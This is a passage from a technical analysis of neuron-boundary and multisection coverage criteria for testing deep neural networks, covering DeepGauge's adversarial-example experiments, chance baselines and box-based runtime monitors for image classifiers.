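SNAC leaves out the lower regions because Ma and colleagues were particularly interested in unusually active neurons, which some interpretability research had linked to useful learned patterns. Neither criterion needs a setting like k. A program stores two flags per neuron, or 32,336 for VGG-19, compared with about 162 million for KMNC at k = 10,000.

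In the three-neuron layer, only x4 takes any neuron out of its range, so NBC and SNAC are both 0 without it. On x4, a outputs 12.0, which covers its upper region, and b outputs −2.4, which covers its lower region. This raises NBC to 2/6 and SNAC to 1/3.

Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 is 1/3 with or without x4, because rescaling removes what is unusual about x4. Neuron a has the highest value in the layer on all four inputs, so its rescaled value is always 1. No other neuron exceeds 0.69, which c reaches on x2.

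Both criteria are monotonic, and neither measures how far a value goes beyond a bound. Once x4 has covered the upper region of a, another test that raises a to 50 adds no coverage. A single test can reach at most 50% NBC because it can't put a neuron both above and below its range, although it could in principle reach 100% SNAC.

Published definitions of NBC differ. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses only the upper bounds, for simplicity, which makes its NBC the same as SNAC. For LeNet-4 on the MNIST test images, this would change the reported NBC from 9.1% to 13.5%. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) keeps both the upper and lower regions, as two separate requirements per neuron, but leaves out the input and output layers.

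### Moving the bounds outward

The stricter variants move each bound outward by 0.5σ or 1σ. In the example, σ is 3.58 for a and 1.41 for b.

| Margin | Upper bound of a | Lower bound of b | NBC | SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −2 | 2/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.5σ | 11.79 | −2.71 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1σ | 13.58 | −3.41 | 0 | 0 |

A wider margin can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* varies the margin in finer steps and also moves the bounds inward. Coverage is high with the inward bounds because the "boundary" then includes part of the normal range.

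The margin leaves a gap between KMNC, which stops at the original bounds, and NBC, which starts beyond the margin. At 1σ, the values of a and b on x4 fall in this gap and count toward neither criterion. A tester who uses a margin and wants to account for every value has to report the values in the gap separately.

The margin separates slight overshoots from large ones. On the MNIST test images, 20 neurons of LeNet-4 exceed their upper bound, but only two exceed it by more than 0.5σ and one by more than 1σ. In VGG-19, SNAC falls less steeply over the same margins, from 4.6% to 3.0% to 2.1%, which means that many of its neurons go well beyond the highest values recorded in profiling.

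A neuron that was always zero in profiling causes a division by zero in KMNC, but not here. Its range is [0, 0] and its σ is zero, so any positive value covers its upper region under all three variants. That seems reasonable, since the neuron was never active on the training data.

### One neuron makes a corner case

*DeepGauge* places an input in the major function region only if every neuron is in range, so a single neuron outside its range makes the input a corner case. The input x4 would be a corner case even if a had stayed below 10.

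*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) shows that, for any continuous distribution, a new value exceeds the highest of n earlier values with an expected probability of 1/(n + 1). By symmetry, the same holds for falling below the lowest. If N is the set of neurons and P is the profiling set, an ordinary new input should on average reach at most 2 × |N| / (|P| + 1) corner-case regions. This bound grows with the number of neurons, so the classification of an input depends on the size of the network.

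For LeNet-5, with 268 neurons and 60,000 profiling images, this is 0.009 regions per image, so fewer than one ordinary image in a hundred should be a corner case. A network with the 94,059 neurons of ResNet-50 and the same number of profiling images could average 3.1 regions per image. Unless a few unusual images account for most of these, a large share of ordinary images would be corner cases. The corner-case label is therefore of little use for a large network unless the tester also reports how many neurons have values outside their ranges.

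NBC measures the share of corner-case regions that the tests reach, regardless of how many inputs reach each one. A thousand corner-case inputs that push only neuron a above 10 cover one of the six regions.

### Regions that no input can reach

If a ReLU neuron was zero on at least one profiling input, its lower region contains only negative numbers and no test can reach it. In the example, this is true of a and c, so only four of the six regions are reachable and NBC can't exceed 66.7%. If a share f of the neurons has a minimum of zero, the highest possible NBC is 1 − f/2. If f = 1, NBC is always half of SNAC and adds no information.

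*DeepGauge* does not report the coverage of the lower regions separately, but it follows from the two published percentages. NBC is the average of upper-region and lower-region coverage, and SNAC is the upper-region coverage, so

lower-region coverage = L / |N| = 2 × NBC − SNAC.

For the original test images, this gives:

| Network | NBC | SNAC | Lower-region coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 43.3% | 38.5% | 48.1% |
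| LeNet-4 | 9.1% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 8.6% | 14.9% | 2.3% |
| VGG-19 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the low coverage of the lower regions to ReLU, which all five networks use. They treat LeNet-1 as an exception and suggest that it may be too simple. The types of layers in the network may explain the exception more specifically. The average of a feature map is zero only if ReLU outputs zero at every position, so many maps probably have a minimum average above zero across the training images, and a test can go below it. The output of a fully connected ReLU neuron is not averaged and is very likely zero for some training image, in which case no test can go lower.

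Based on the reconstructed layer sizes, LeNet-1 has no hidden fully connected neurons, while LeNet-4 has 84 and LeNet-5 has 204. Such neurons make up about half of VGG-19's neurons. ResNet-50 has none, and of the four networks other than LeNet-1, its lower-region coverage is closest to its strong neuron activation coverage. The absence of hidden fully connected neurons explains why tests can reach LeNet-1's lower regions, but not why they reach nearly half of them.

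The region above a neuron's training maximum can be unreachable too. A softmax output can't exceed 1, so if it was rounded to exactly 1 for any training image, no test input can produce a higher value.

A tester can leave out the lower regions of ReLU neurons whose minimum is zero, since those regions are unreachable. The example suite would then score 2/4 instead of 2/6. This only partly solves the problem, because a region may contain values that the neuron could output but that no realistic image would produce.

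### How much coverage chance predicts

*DeepGauge* gives no baseline for how often ordinary test inputs exceed the bounds by chance. This report uses the earlier formula m / (n + m), for n profiling inputs and m tests, which applies a standard result about sample maxima to the paper's figures. For MNIST it gives 14.3%. Treating the tests as 10,000 independent chances of 1/60,001 would give 15.4%, which is too high because all the tests face the same bound. If one unusual training image has set that bound very high, probably none of the tests will exceed it. The error grows with the size of the test suite. With as many tests as profiling inputs, assuming independence would give about 63%, but the correct answer is one half, as *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) derives for any continuous distribution.

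The baseline also applies to the lower regions, except those that ReLU makes unreachable. The next table assumes that the unreachable regions are the lower regions of all hidden fully connected neurons and no others. The numbers of regions reached are calculated from the published percentages.

| Network | Upper regions expected | Upper regions reached | Lower regions expected | Lower regions reached |
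|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 7.4 | 20 | 7.4 | 25 |
| LeNet-4 | 21.1 | 20 | 9.1 | 7 |
| LeNet-5 | 38.3 | 40 | 9.1 | 6 |

In LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, the counts for the lower regions are also close to what chance would produce, so an SNAC of 14.9% is not evidence that the test images trigger unusual behaviour.

LeNet-1, by contrast, reached 20 upper regions. If its 52 neurons were independent, the number reached would have a standard deviation of about 2.5, and 20 would be five standard deviations above the expected value. But the neurons aren't independent. In the extreme case where all neurons peaked on the same image, SNAC would be 100% with a probability of one in seven and 0% otherwise. The average would still be 14.3%, but the result for a single test set could be far from it. The published figures don't show whether LeNet-1's high coverage comes from this dependence or from a real difference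 between the training and test images.

On ImageNet, the 5,000 test photographs should exceed about 0.4% of the upper bounds if Ma and colleagues profiled on all 1.4 million training images. The reported values are more than ten times as high, at 4.6% for VGG-19 and 4.7% for ResNet-50. The researchers may have profiled on fewer images, and about 100,000 would produce both values by chance alone. The test photographs may also differ from the training ones, or the researchers may have cropped them differently. The paper gives the size of the profiling set only for MNIST, so a reader can't tell these explanations apart.

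The calculation has other limits:

- It assumes that training and test values are interchangeable, although the network has fitted its weights to the training images only. A network that has memorised part of its training data may respond differently to new images from the same source.
- It gives no baseline for the variants with a margin. How often a new maximum exceeds the old one by 0.5σ depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.
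- It treats every test as a fresh input. Twenty thousand fresh MNIST images would raise the baseline to 25%, but 10,000 images plus an altered copy of each don't amount to 20,000 fresh ones. This complicates the 2018 experiments, where each adversarial suite was twice the size of the original test set.

### The same comparison as a run-time alarm

Some monitoring tools compare neuron values with recorded ranges while a network is in use and raise an alarm when a value falls outside them. They are needed because a classifier assigns one of its known classes even to an input that belongs to none of them, and its confidence does not reliably show when this has happened. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified about 4,000 of them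 as digits with a probability of at least 0.95.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor for such inputs. It works as follows:

1. Choose one or more layers close to the output.
2. Run the labelled training data through the network and keep the activation values for the images that it classifies correctly.
3. Separate these values by class, and divide each class into clusters of similar images.
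4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron in the layer. Together these intervals form a "box".
5. In use, let the network predict a class, then check whether the layer's values lie inside one of the boxes for that class. If not, reject the prediction and output a warning.

The separate boxes make the monitor stricter than *DeepGauge*'s single range per neuron. In the paper's example, a layer has two neurons and the network has two classes. For one class, the values lie between 0 and 0.04 on the first neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 on the second. For the other class, the ranges are 0.30 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51. An input that gives the values 0.2 and 0.4 is outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it whatever the network predicts. With one range per neuron over all the data, [0, 0.52] and [0.27, 0.51], the input would count as normal and add nothing to NBC.

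Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs. They trained each network on only some of the classes, then ran it on test images from all classes. The digit monitor took about two seconds to check four layers for 10,000 images. An older method that records only which neurons are on or off took 17 seconds for a single layer.

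The monitor never rejects an image used to build its boxes, just as the profiling set always scores zero on NBC. It can still reject new images of known classes. Henzinger and colleagues found that adding the test images of those classes to the boxes removed these false alarms and often barely changed how many unknown images the monitor caught. In one digit experiment with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to avoid false alarms. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for stable boxes, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

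The chance calculation suggests why small classes are a problem. With a single box around 1,000 images in a layer of 84 neurons (the size of the last hidden layer in the traffic-sign network), an ordinary new image has up to a 17% chance of causing a false alarm. Lower bounds of zero reduce this chance, and splitting the class into clusters increases it.

Larger boxes also let more unknown images through, and adjusting the bounds cannot catch an input whose values are each normal on their own. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together on the training data. An input that makes one high and the other low is unusual, yet both values can lie inside their ranges. Cheng and colleagues use a case like this to explain why some monitors use a distance measure that accounts for the relations between neurons.

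*TensorFuzz* (2018) makes the related objection that NBC treats neurons independently, so a few examples can cover everything. NBC does treat neurons independently by definition, but the claim about a few examples doesn't fit the *DeepGauge* results for ordinary images, where 10,000 tests left more than 90% of the regions in LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 uncovered. Deliberately extreme inputs might still cover many regions at once.

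In the digit experiment, Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which also limit the sums and differences of every pair of neurons in a layer. Plain boxes on four layers caught more unknown images than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The comparison somewhat favours boxes because they used more layers.

It is less clear how box monitors compare with other kinds. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) included the box monitor in a tool with 19 monitors but left it out of their ranking, because it has no single threshold from which to compute the ranking score. Results for the ranked monitors depended heavily on the kind of unfamiliar input. For example, one method was the best at detecting added noise but among the worst on images with inverted colours.

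The ranges can also be used to correct values. The method in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) reduces an excessive value to the bound, for example from 1,026 to 1,000, so that a fault during the computation is less likely to corrupt the output. The method raises no alarm, and the network continues computing with the restricted value.

A monitor's success only indirectly supports NBC and SNAC as testing criteria. Henzinger and colleagues detect inputs from unknown classes, on which any prediction is wrong, and treat errors on known classes as a separate problem. In addition, a tester who tries to raise NBC looks for inputs that a monitor would reject, so if the finished system has a monitor, some of the errors found this way would never reach its users.

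## The 2018 experiments and the comparison with neuron coverage

Ma and colleagues tested their criteria by adding adversarial examples to ordinary test suites and measuring how much coverage rose. They used three digit classifiers from the 1990s LeNet family and two photograph classifiers from the mid-2010s, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The results therefore don't carry over directly to the much larger models in use today.

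The procedure had four steps:

1. Profile each network on training images (all 60,000 from MNIST for the LeNets).
2. Measure the coverage of an ordinary test suite. This was either the 10,000 MNIST test images or 5,000 photographs sampled across the 1,000 ImageNet categories.
3. Attack the network with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW in turn, each time producing as many altered images as the ordinary suite contains.
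4. Add one set of altered images to the ordinary suite and measure coverage again.

Step 4 doubled each test suite, to 20,000 digits or 10,000 photographs. Each network needed its own altered images because the attacks depend on its weights. The researchers could not get JSMA to run on the two large networks. The experiments used 14 settings of the criteria, produced 322 coverage results and took months on a computer cluster.

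*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* points out that the 2018 paper has no method for generating tests to raise coverage. Its experiments measure the coverage of inputs meant to cause errors, rather than raising coverage and counting the errors found.

### Coverage with attacked images added

The table gives the results for three of the five networks. KMNC uses k = 10,000, and NBC and SNAC use no margin.

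| Network | Criterion | Original suite | + FGSM | + BIM | + JSMA | + CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | KMNC | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| LeNet-4 | NBC | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| LeNet-4 | SNAC | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| VGG-19 | KMNC | 13.5% | 18.8% | 19.1% | – | 18.5% |
| VGG-19 | NBC | 2.8% | 8.7% | 7.4% | – | 2.9% |
| VGG-19 | SNAC | 4.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% | – | 4.7% |
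| ResNet-50 | KMNC | 22.8% | 29.3% | 29.6% | – | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50 | NBC | 4.1% | 6.9% | 11.5% | – | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50 | SNAC | 4.7% | 7.0% | 13.1% | – | 5.4% |

Almost every coverage figure goes up. Ma and colleagues report a 280% increase in NBC for ResNet-50 with BIM, but the rise from 4.1% to 11.5% is an increase of 180%.

LeNet-4 has only 148 neurons, so the percentages convert exactly into counts. The two attacks affect opposite ends of the normal ranges. Adding the JSMA images to the suite raises the number of upper regions reached from 20 to 41 and leaves the lower regions at seven. Adding 10,000 CW images raises the lower regions from seven to eleven and leaves the upper regions at 20, so SNAC does not change.

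The researchers noticed that CW images were harder to distinguish by coverage, and they suggest that the attack's very small changes disturb the network's internal values less. They also call CW arguably the most effective attack, judged by success rate for a minimal change. If that holds for these networks, the attack most likely to cause errors has the smallest effect on NBC and SNAC. The paper does not report how many images from each attack the networks got wrong, so readers can't compare the rise in coverage with the number of errors.

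### Neuron coverage on the same suites

Ma and colleagues also measured neuron coverage on the same suites, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. The first number in each cell of the next table is for the original suite, and the second is the highest result with any attack added. A single number means that no attack changed the result.

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
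|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3 → 99.6% | 99.92% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 73.1 → 80.8% | 79.1 → 85.8% | 85.1 → 86.9% | 68.5 → 69.4% | 87.9 → 88.7% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 68.2% | 73.5 → 73.9% | 57.2% | 70.6 → 71.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 66.2 → 66.9% | 65.3 → 67.2% | 56.5 → 56.7% | 8.6 → 9.4% |

DeepGauge calls the neuron coverage results "almost the same" at every setting and concludes that neuron coverage cannot distinguish ordinary test data from adversarial examples. It argues that the finer criteria capture the small internal differences where the errors lie.

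That description fits 18 of the 20 cells well. The exceptions are LeNet-1 and LeNet-4 at a threshold of 0.2. On LeNet-4, the four attacks raised neuron coverage at this threshold by 2.7 to 6.7 percentage points, almost as much as they raised KMNC at k = 1,000 (3.2 to 7.3 points).

The results at a threshold of 0 were flat because the original suite had already covered almost every neuron. After rescaling, a neuron counts as covered unless it has the lowest value in its layer on every input. Only two of LeNet-5's 268 neurons were left uncovered, so additional images could not have raised coverage by more than 0.7 points. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two unusual inputs are enough for 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, and that a tester can still find many more such inputs after that.

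At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, neuron coverage is far below 100% but still barely changes. The layer sizes reconstructed earlier suggest why. LeNet-1's 38.5% is 20 of 52 neurons, which equals the number of its outputs counted twice. VGG-19's 56.5% to 57.2% is close to the 56.9% of its neurons that are in fully connected layers. The tool probably rescaled each convolutional layer as a whole before averaging its maps. A map would then need strong responses across most of its positions to average more than 0.5, and few maps have them. In a fully connected layer, the highest neuron is always rescaled to 1.

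If this is right, ten correctly recognised digits, one of each kind, would have been enough to bring LeNet-1 to 38.5%, and neither the other 9,990 test images nor the attacks added anything. No neurons remained that could raise coverage, so the flat result with adversarial examples is not evidence about how the measure responds to errors in particular. Coverage would probably have stayed flat with 10,000 more ordinary digits too.

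### What doubling the suite does to KMNC

The fine criteria have the opposite problem. They have so many uncovered objectives that almost any new input raises coverage. All of them are monotonic, so adding inputs could not have lowered coverage. Attributing a rise to errors would require comparing it with the rise from adding the same number of ordinary images, and the paper does not make that comparison.

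Its figures nevertheless allow an estimate for KMNC. Expected KMNC depends almost entirely on the ratio of tests to sections, as long as the values are spread fairly evenly within each small part of a neuron's range. Doubling the number of tests at k = 10,000 should therefore give about the same KMNC as using the original tests at k = 5,000. Ma and colleagues measured the original suites at k = 1,000 and k = 10,000, and interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale gives a value for k = 5,000.

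| Network | Original suite, k = 1,000 | Original suite, k = 10,000 | Estimate for twice as many ordinary images, k = 10,000 | Reported with attacks added, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 64.5% | 37.3% | 45.5% | 46.6–51.5% |
| LeNet-4 | 70.4% | 39.7% | 48.9% | 49.7–52.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 68.5% | 37.2% | 46.6% | 46.0–48.8% |
| VGG-19 | 32.2% | 13.5% | 19.1% | 18.5–19.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0% | 22.8% | 28.9% | 29.3–29.6% |

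The estimates are close to the reported results for all five networks. For the two photograph classifiers, they differ by less than one percentage point. The largest gap is six points, for LeNet-1 with JSMA, so the attack may have some additional effect on the small networks. However, the interpolation is rough. For LeNet-4, the two measurements are compatible with anything from about 44% to 57%, depending on how the values cluster, and all four results with attacks lie inside that range.

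At this setting, a slightly altered copy of an image raises KMNC almost as much as a new image does. As with the shuffled film reviews, small changes are enough to move values into neighbouring sections when k is large, and in the sparse parts of the range those sections are probably still empty. This would also explain why the type of attack has so little effect on KMNC. LeNet-4's KMNC differs by at most 2.6 points across the four attacks, while its SNAC ranges from 13.5% to 27.7%.

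The size of the rise also depends on k. Adding the CW images to LeNet-4's suite raises KMNC by 4.1 points at k = 1,000 and by 10.4 points at k = 10,000. The images and the number of errors are the same in both cases. On the paper's companion website, Ma and colleagues attribute the larger increase at k = 10,000 to the finer sections.

Suite size also complicates comparisons between networks. The researchers compare a KMNC of 48.6% for LeNet-1 with 18.8% for VGG-19, both with FGSM and k = 10,000, but the LeNet-1 suite had 20,000 images and the VGG-19 suite had 10,000. LeNet-1 still scores higher at equal size, since its original 10,000 images alone reach 37.3%. The researchers also warn against concluding that more complex networks are harder to cover, because ResNet-50 is larger than VGG-19 and has a higher KMNC.

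The paper's most extreme case is a criterion that records which neuron is most active in each layer and counts the distinct combinations. On ResNet-50, the original 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 combinations. Adding the adversarial images generated by either FGSM or BIM raised the count to 9,998. Nearly every image had its own combination, so the criterion mostly measured the number of images.

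### Whether chance explains NBC and SNAC

As calculated earlier, 20,000 fresh MNIST images should exceed the upper bounds of 25% of the neurons by chance alone. Across LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, seven of the eight suites with attacked images score below 25%.

| Network | Expected with 10,000 ordinary images | Original suite | Expected with 20,000 ordinary images | + FGSM | + BIM | + JSMA | + CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
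| LeNet-4 | 14.3% | 13.5% | 25% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 14.3% | 14.9% | 25% | 16.4% | 20.2% | 23.5% | 14.9% |

So a tester who wanted higher SNAC would usually do better to collect another 10,000 ordinary digits than to attack the existing ones. LeNet-5 gets about one ordinary digit in a hundred wrong, so the suite with higher SNAC could easily produce far fewer errors. As before, the 25% is an average, and a particular test set could differ from it considerably. The comparison excludes LeNet-1 because its original suite is already far above the baseline, at 38.5%.

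An exact copy of an image adds nothing to SNAC, and a slightly altered copy takes a neuron past its training maximum only if the original had already come close. Harmless altered copies would therefore score near the original suite, at about 14%, so using 25% as their score would be unfair to the attacks. The rise from 13.5% to 18.9% with BIM may well be a real effect of the altered pixels. Testing whether the rise is related to the wrong outputs would require a second control, made up of copies with random changes of the same size that the network still classifies correctly.

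The size of the profiling set for the photographs is uncertain, but whatever its size, doubling a suite with fresh ordinary images from the same source can at most double its expected coverage. The added images have the same chance of reaching a given region as the original ones, and the chance that at least one of the two groups reaches it can't be more than the sum of their chances. This holds for NBC and SNAC with any margin.

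Several results exceed that limit:

- FGSM raises VGG-19's SNAC from 4.6% to 10.5%, a factor of 2.3. With the bounds moved outward by one standard deviation, SNAC goes from 2.1% to 6.3%, a factor of 3.
- BIM raises ResNet-50's SNAC from 4.7% to 13.1%, a factor of 2.8. With the same margin, it goes from 1.3% to 6.1%, a factor of 4.7.
- JSMA raises LeNet-4's SNAC by a factor of just over two. With a margin of half a standard deviation, the number of neurons goes from two to eight, which is a factor of four but a very small count.

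The first two are unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the photographs, given how many neurons are involved. These attacks push the photograph classifiers outside their normal ranges, often far outside, and do so more than additional ordinary photographs would. This is the best evidence in the paper that the boundary criteria measure something other than suite size. The ratios also grow with the margin, although the absolute increases shrink, so a tester looking for unusual activity might prefer the stricter variants.

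CW doesn't fit this pattern. It raises VGG-19's NBC only from 2.8% to 2.9% and its SNAC from 4.6% to 4.7%. If chance alone had produced the original 4.6%, another 5,000 ordinary photographs would have raised SNAC to about 9%. Unlike FGSM and BIM, CW minimizes the size of its changes. NBC and SNAC seem to depend on the size and kind of the disturbance, and its size doesn't determine whether the network makes an error.

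### From higher coverage to more errors

Ma and colleagues reason that because adversarial examples reveal defects and raise coverage, raising coverage could to some extent improve the detection of defects. This doesn't follow, because additional ordinary images also raise coverage and most of them reveal no defects. The researchers acknowledge that higher coverage under their criteria, as in traditional software, doesn't necessarily mean that tests will find new defects. They add that better-defined criteria should be much more effective at finding defects, but the experiments don't test this, because none of the test suites was built to increase coverage.

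They also conclude that defects can occur both inside and outside the normal ranges, since attacked images raise KMNC as well as NBC and SNAC. This is probably true, but the percentages don't prove it. An image with one neuron out of range still adds to KMNC through its other neurons, as x4 did in the worked example. To show that errors occur in the major function region as the paper defines it, the researchers would have needed to count the misclassified images that keep every neuron in range.

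Controlling for suite size would not have been hard. The experiments used 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, so another 5,000 ordinary ones were available for each comparison. MNIST has only 10,000 test images, but the researchers could have started with half of them, then added either the other half or attacked copies of the first half. Both suites would have had 10,000 images, so any difference in coverage would have come from the attack.

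Later studies added such controls. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) used suites of equal size, and Ren and colleagues used harmless noisy inputs. They found little evidence that errors in themselves raise coverage.

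## Whether higher coverage goes with more errors in image models

The claim that higher coverage goes with more errors can mean several things. Coverage may rise when someone adds misclassified inputs to a test suite. Of two suites of the same size, the one with higher coverage may contain more errors. Or retraining a network on high-coverage tests may make it more reliable. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, coverage may rise with every added error but still be useless for choosing between two suites. Retraining on a suite with many errors may also do little to make a network more reliable.

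### Adding errors to a test suite

The 2018 experiments doubled each suite by adding attacked images but included no comparison with suites doubled by adding ordinary images. Chen, Yan and colleagues made that comparison for KMNC in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020). They used ResNet-20, a small classifier, and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. Half of the test images formed the starting suite.

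| Suite | KMNC |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus the other 5,000 ordinary images | 64.50% |
| The same, plus 5,000 images attacked with CW | 63.83% |

Adding the adversarial images raised coverage by 5.30 percentage points, slightly less than the 5.97 points from adding ordinary ones. This result comes from one network and one attack, and does not cover NBC or SNAC. It agrees with the estimate from *DeepGauge*'s figures, in which doubling the size of the test suite could explain nearly all of the rise in KMNC.

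Kim and colleagues describe a control that Yuan and colleagues ran to separate the effect of altered pixels from that of wrong outputs. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with CW or with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps like BIM but starts from a random point near the original image. They kept the alterations too weak to change the network's predictions. They reasoned that the full set of 10,000 ordinary test images should have higher coverage than these 1,000, but only their own covariance-based measure gave that order. They concluded that the older criteria respond to how much an attack disturbs the network, whether or not the output changes.

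*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a reason why finer criteria have trouble with errors in particular. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples spread throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. If each of LeNet-5's 268 neurons has 1,000 sections, an input can produce any of 1,000^268 = 10^804 combinations of sections, but MNIST has only 70,000 images. Nearly every combination therefore contains no natural images, and an attacker who searches for errors can find them in many places. The paper concludes that the fault detection reported in earlier work was probably due more to this search than to high coverage.

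KMNC ignores these combinations, so it needs far fewer than 10^804 tests, but ignoring them makes the difficulty worse in one respect. If an adversarial example puts a neuron in a section that an ordinary image has already covered, KMNC does not rise for that neuron, even though the network gets the example wrong.

### Suites of equal size

The main experiment of Chen, Yan and colleagues compared suites of the same size. They chose nine pairs of network and dataset, ranging from LeNet-5 on digits to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and including steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each pair they proceeded as follows:

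1. Attack the original test inputs to produce as many altered inputs as there are originals.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it as the share of originals in a suite of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs.
3. Fill the suite at random from the originals and the altered inputs in that proportion.
4. Repeat this until there are 500 suites for each size and each attack.
5. Correlate the coverage of the suites with the share of attacked inputs, and separately with the share of inputs that the network gets wrong.

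The two shares differ because some attacks fail and because networks also misclassify ordinary inputs. The researchers added suites with no attacked inputs when analyzing the share of wrong outputs.

They measured KMNC (with k = 1,000), NBC, SNAC, neuron coverage and a criterion for the most active neurons in each layer. In general, none of the five had even a moderate positive correlation with either share. SNAC did best, which the researchers take as a sign that the upper corner-case regions matter. Surprise coverage, which measures how unusual an input's activation values are compared with those of the training data, did better than all five. Its likelihood-based version had at least a moderate correlation on more than half of the pairs. The researchers later revised the paper as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, and some of the conclusions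 in that version are more positive.

SNAC's lead over NBC as an indicator of errors is a little surprising, because NBC is the more demanding criterion. A suite that reaches every corner-case region also reaches every upper one, so full NBC implies full SNAC. Testers call this subsumption, but Kim and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that the subsuming criterion will find more faults.

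This design may also favour SNAC over KMNC. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if a tester profiles on all of them, 100 ordinary tests should exceed only about 0.2% of the upper bounds, and 1,000 tests about 2%. Ordinary images therefore add little to SNAC, and most of its variation can come from the attacked ones. With 100 tests and k = 1,000, KMNC can't exceed 10%, and tests spread uniformly at random over each range would reach about 9.5%. KMNC scores for suites of that size differ only in how often tests land in the same section. A smaller k might have tested KMNC more fairly.

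There is another difficulty with correlating coverage and the share of attacked inputs. Suppose, as an extreme case, that ordinary inputs spread evenly over one half of a neuron's sections and attacked inputs over the other half. With 1,000 tests and k = 1,000, the expected coverage is:

| Share of attacked inputs | Expected KMNC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 63.2% |
| 100% | 43.2% |

In this example, replacing some ordinary inputs with attacked ones raises coverage a great deal, yet the correlation over the whole range is zero because the relation rises and then falls. Real inputs overlap far more, so the effect is probably much smaller for them. A correlation near zero shows that a tester can't infer the share of errors from the coverage percentage, which the claim about equal-size suites requires, though it doesn't prove that a criterion is insensitive to attacked inputs.

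*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which presents a tool for comparing such criteria, similarly found that many of them were not sensitive to the tests' functional diversity or ability to detect defects.

Researchers disagree about whether to hold suite size fixed, even for ordinary programs. *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes substantial confusion about whether and how to do it. Fixing the size suits a tester who can label only 1,000 images and wants to know which ones to pick. A tester who can add tests freely may instead want to use coverage to decide when to stop, which equal-size experiments don't address.

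### What Harel-Canada and colleagues measured

Harel-Canada and colleagues also fixed the size of their test suites at 100 images, with every class equally represented. They measured only neuron coverage, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, so their results don't directly concern KMNC, NBC or SNAC.

To vary coverage deliberately across test suites, the researchers added a term to the CW and PGD attacks that rewards spreading a layer's activity more evenly over its neurons, which lifts inactive neurons above the threshold. They varied the term's weight and other settings to generate 2,095 suites for eight networks. They then correlated neuron coverage with the attack's success rate for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold.

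Only two of the 64 correlations were both positive and strong (0.7 or more), while 33 were negative and eight had no value. Both strong positive correlations came from the same fully connected digit network under the CW attack, at two different thresholds. At the same thresholds under the PGD attack, that network's correlations were slightly negative. ResNet56 had moderate positive correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 at those thresholds under both attacks.

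Only one of the 33 negative results is strong. The term added to raise coverage also weakens the attack, because the two compete over the same pixels. The attack's average success rate was 65% without the term, 53% at the lowest weight and 35% at the highest. The term would therefore produce a negative correlation even if coverage had nothing to do with errors. The experiment is good evidence against making neuron coverage the goal of an attack, which Harel-Canada and colleagues also warn against, but it is weaker evidence about test suites whose coverage differs for some other reason.

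They also found that coverage correlated negatively with how natural the images looked in 44 of 64 cases. Coverage had 21 negative correlations with how evenly the network spread its predictions across the possible classes, because raising coverage tended to push images toward particular classes.

### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, varied the networks and kept the tests the same. They trained 14 networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, with examples from FGSM, JSMA or CW added to its training data, for a total of 100 networks. They measured the coverage that the ordinary test images achieved on each network and compared it with two estimates of robustness. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an input must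 be before the prediction can change. The Lipschitz constant, computed from the weights alone, limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

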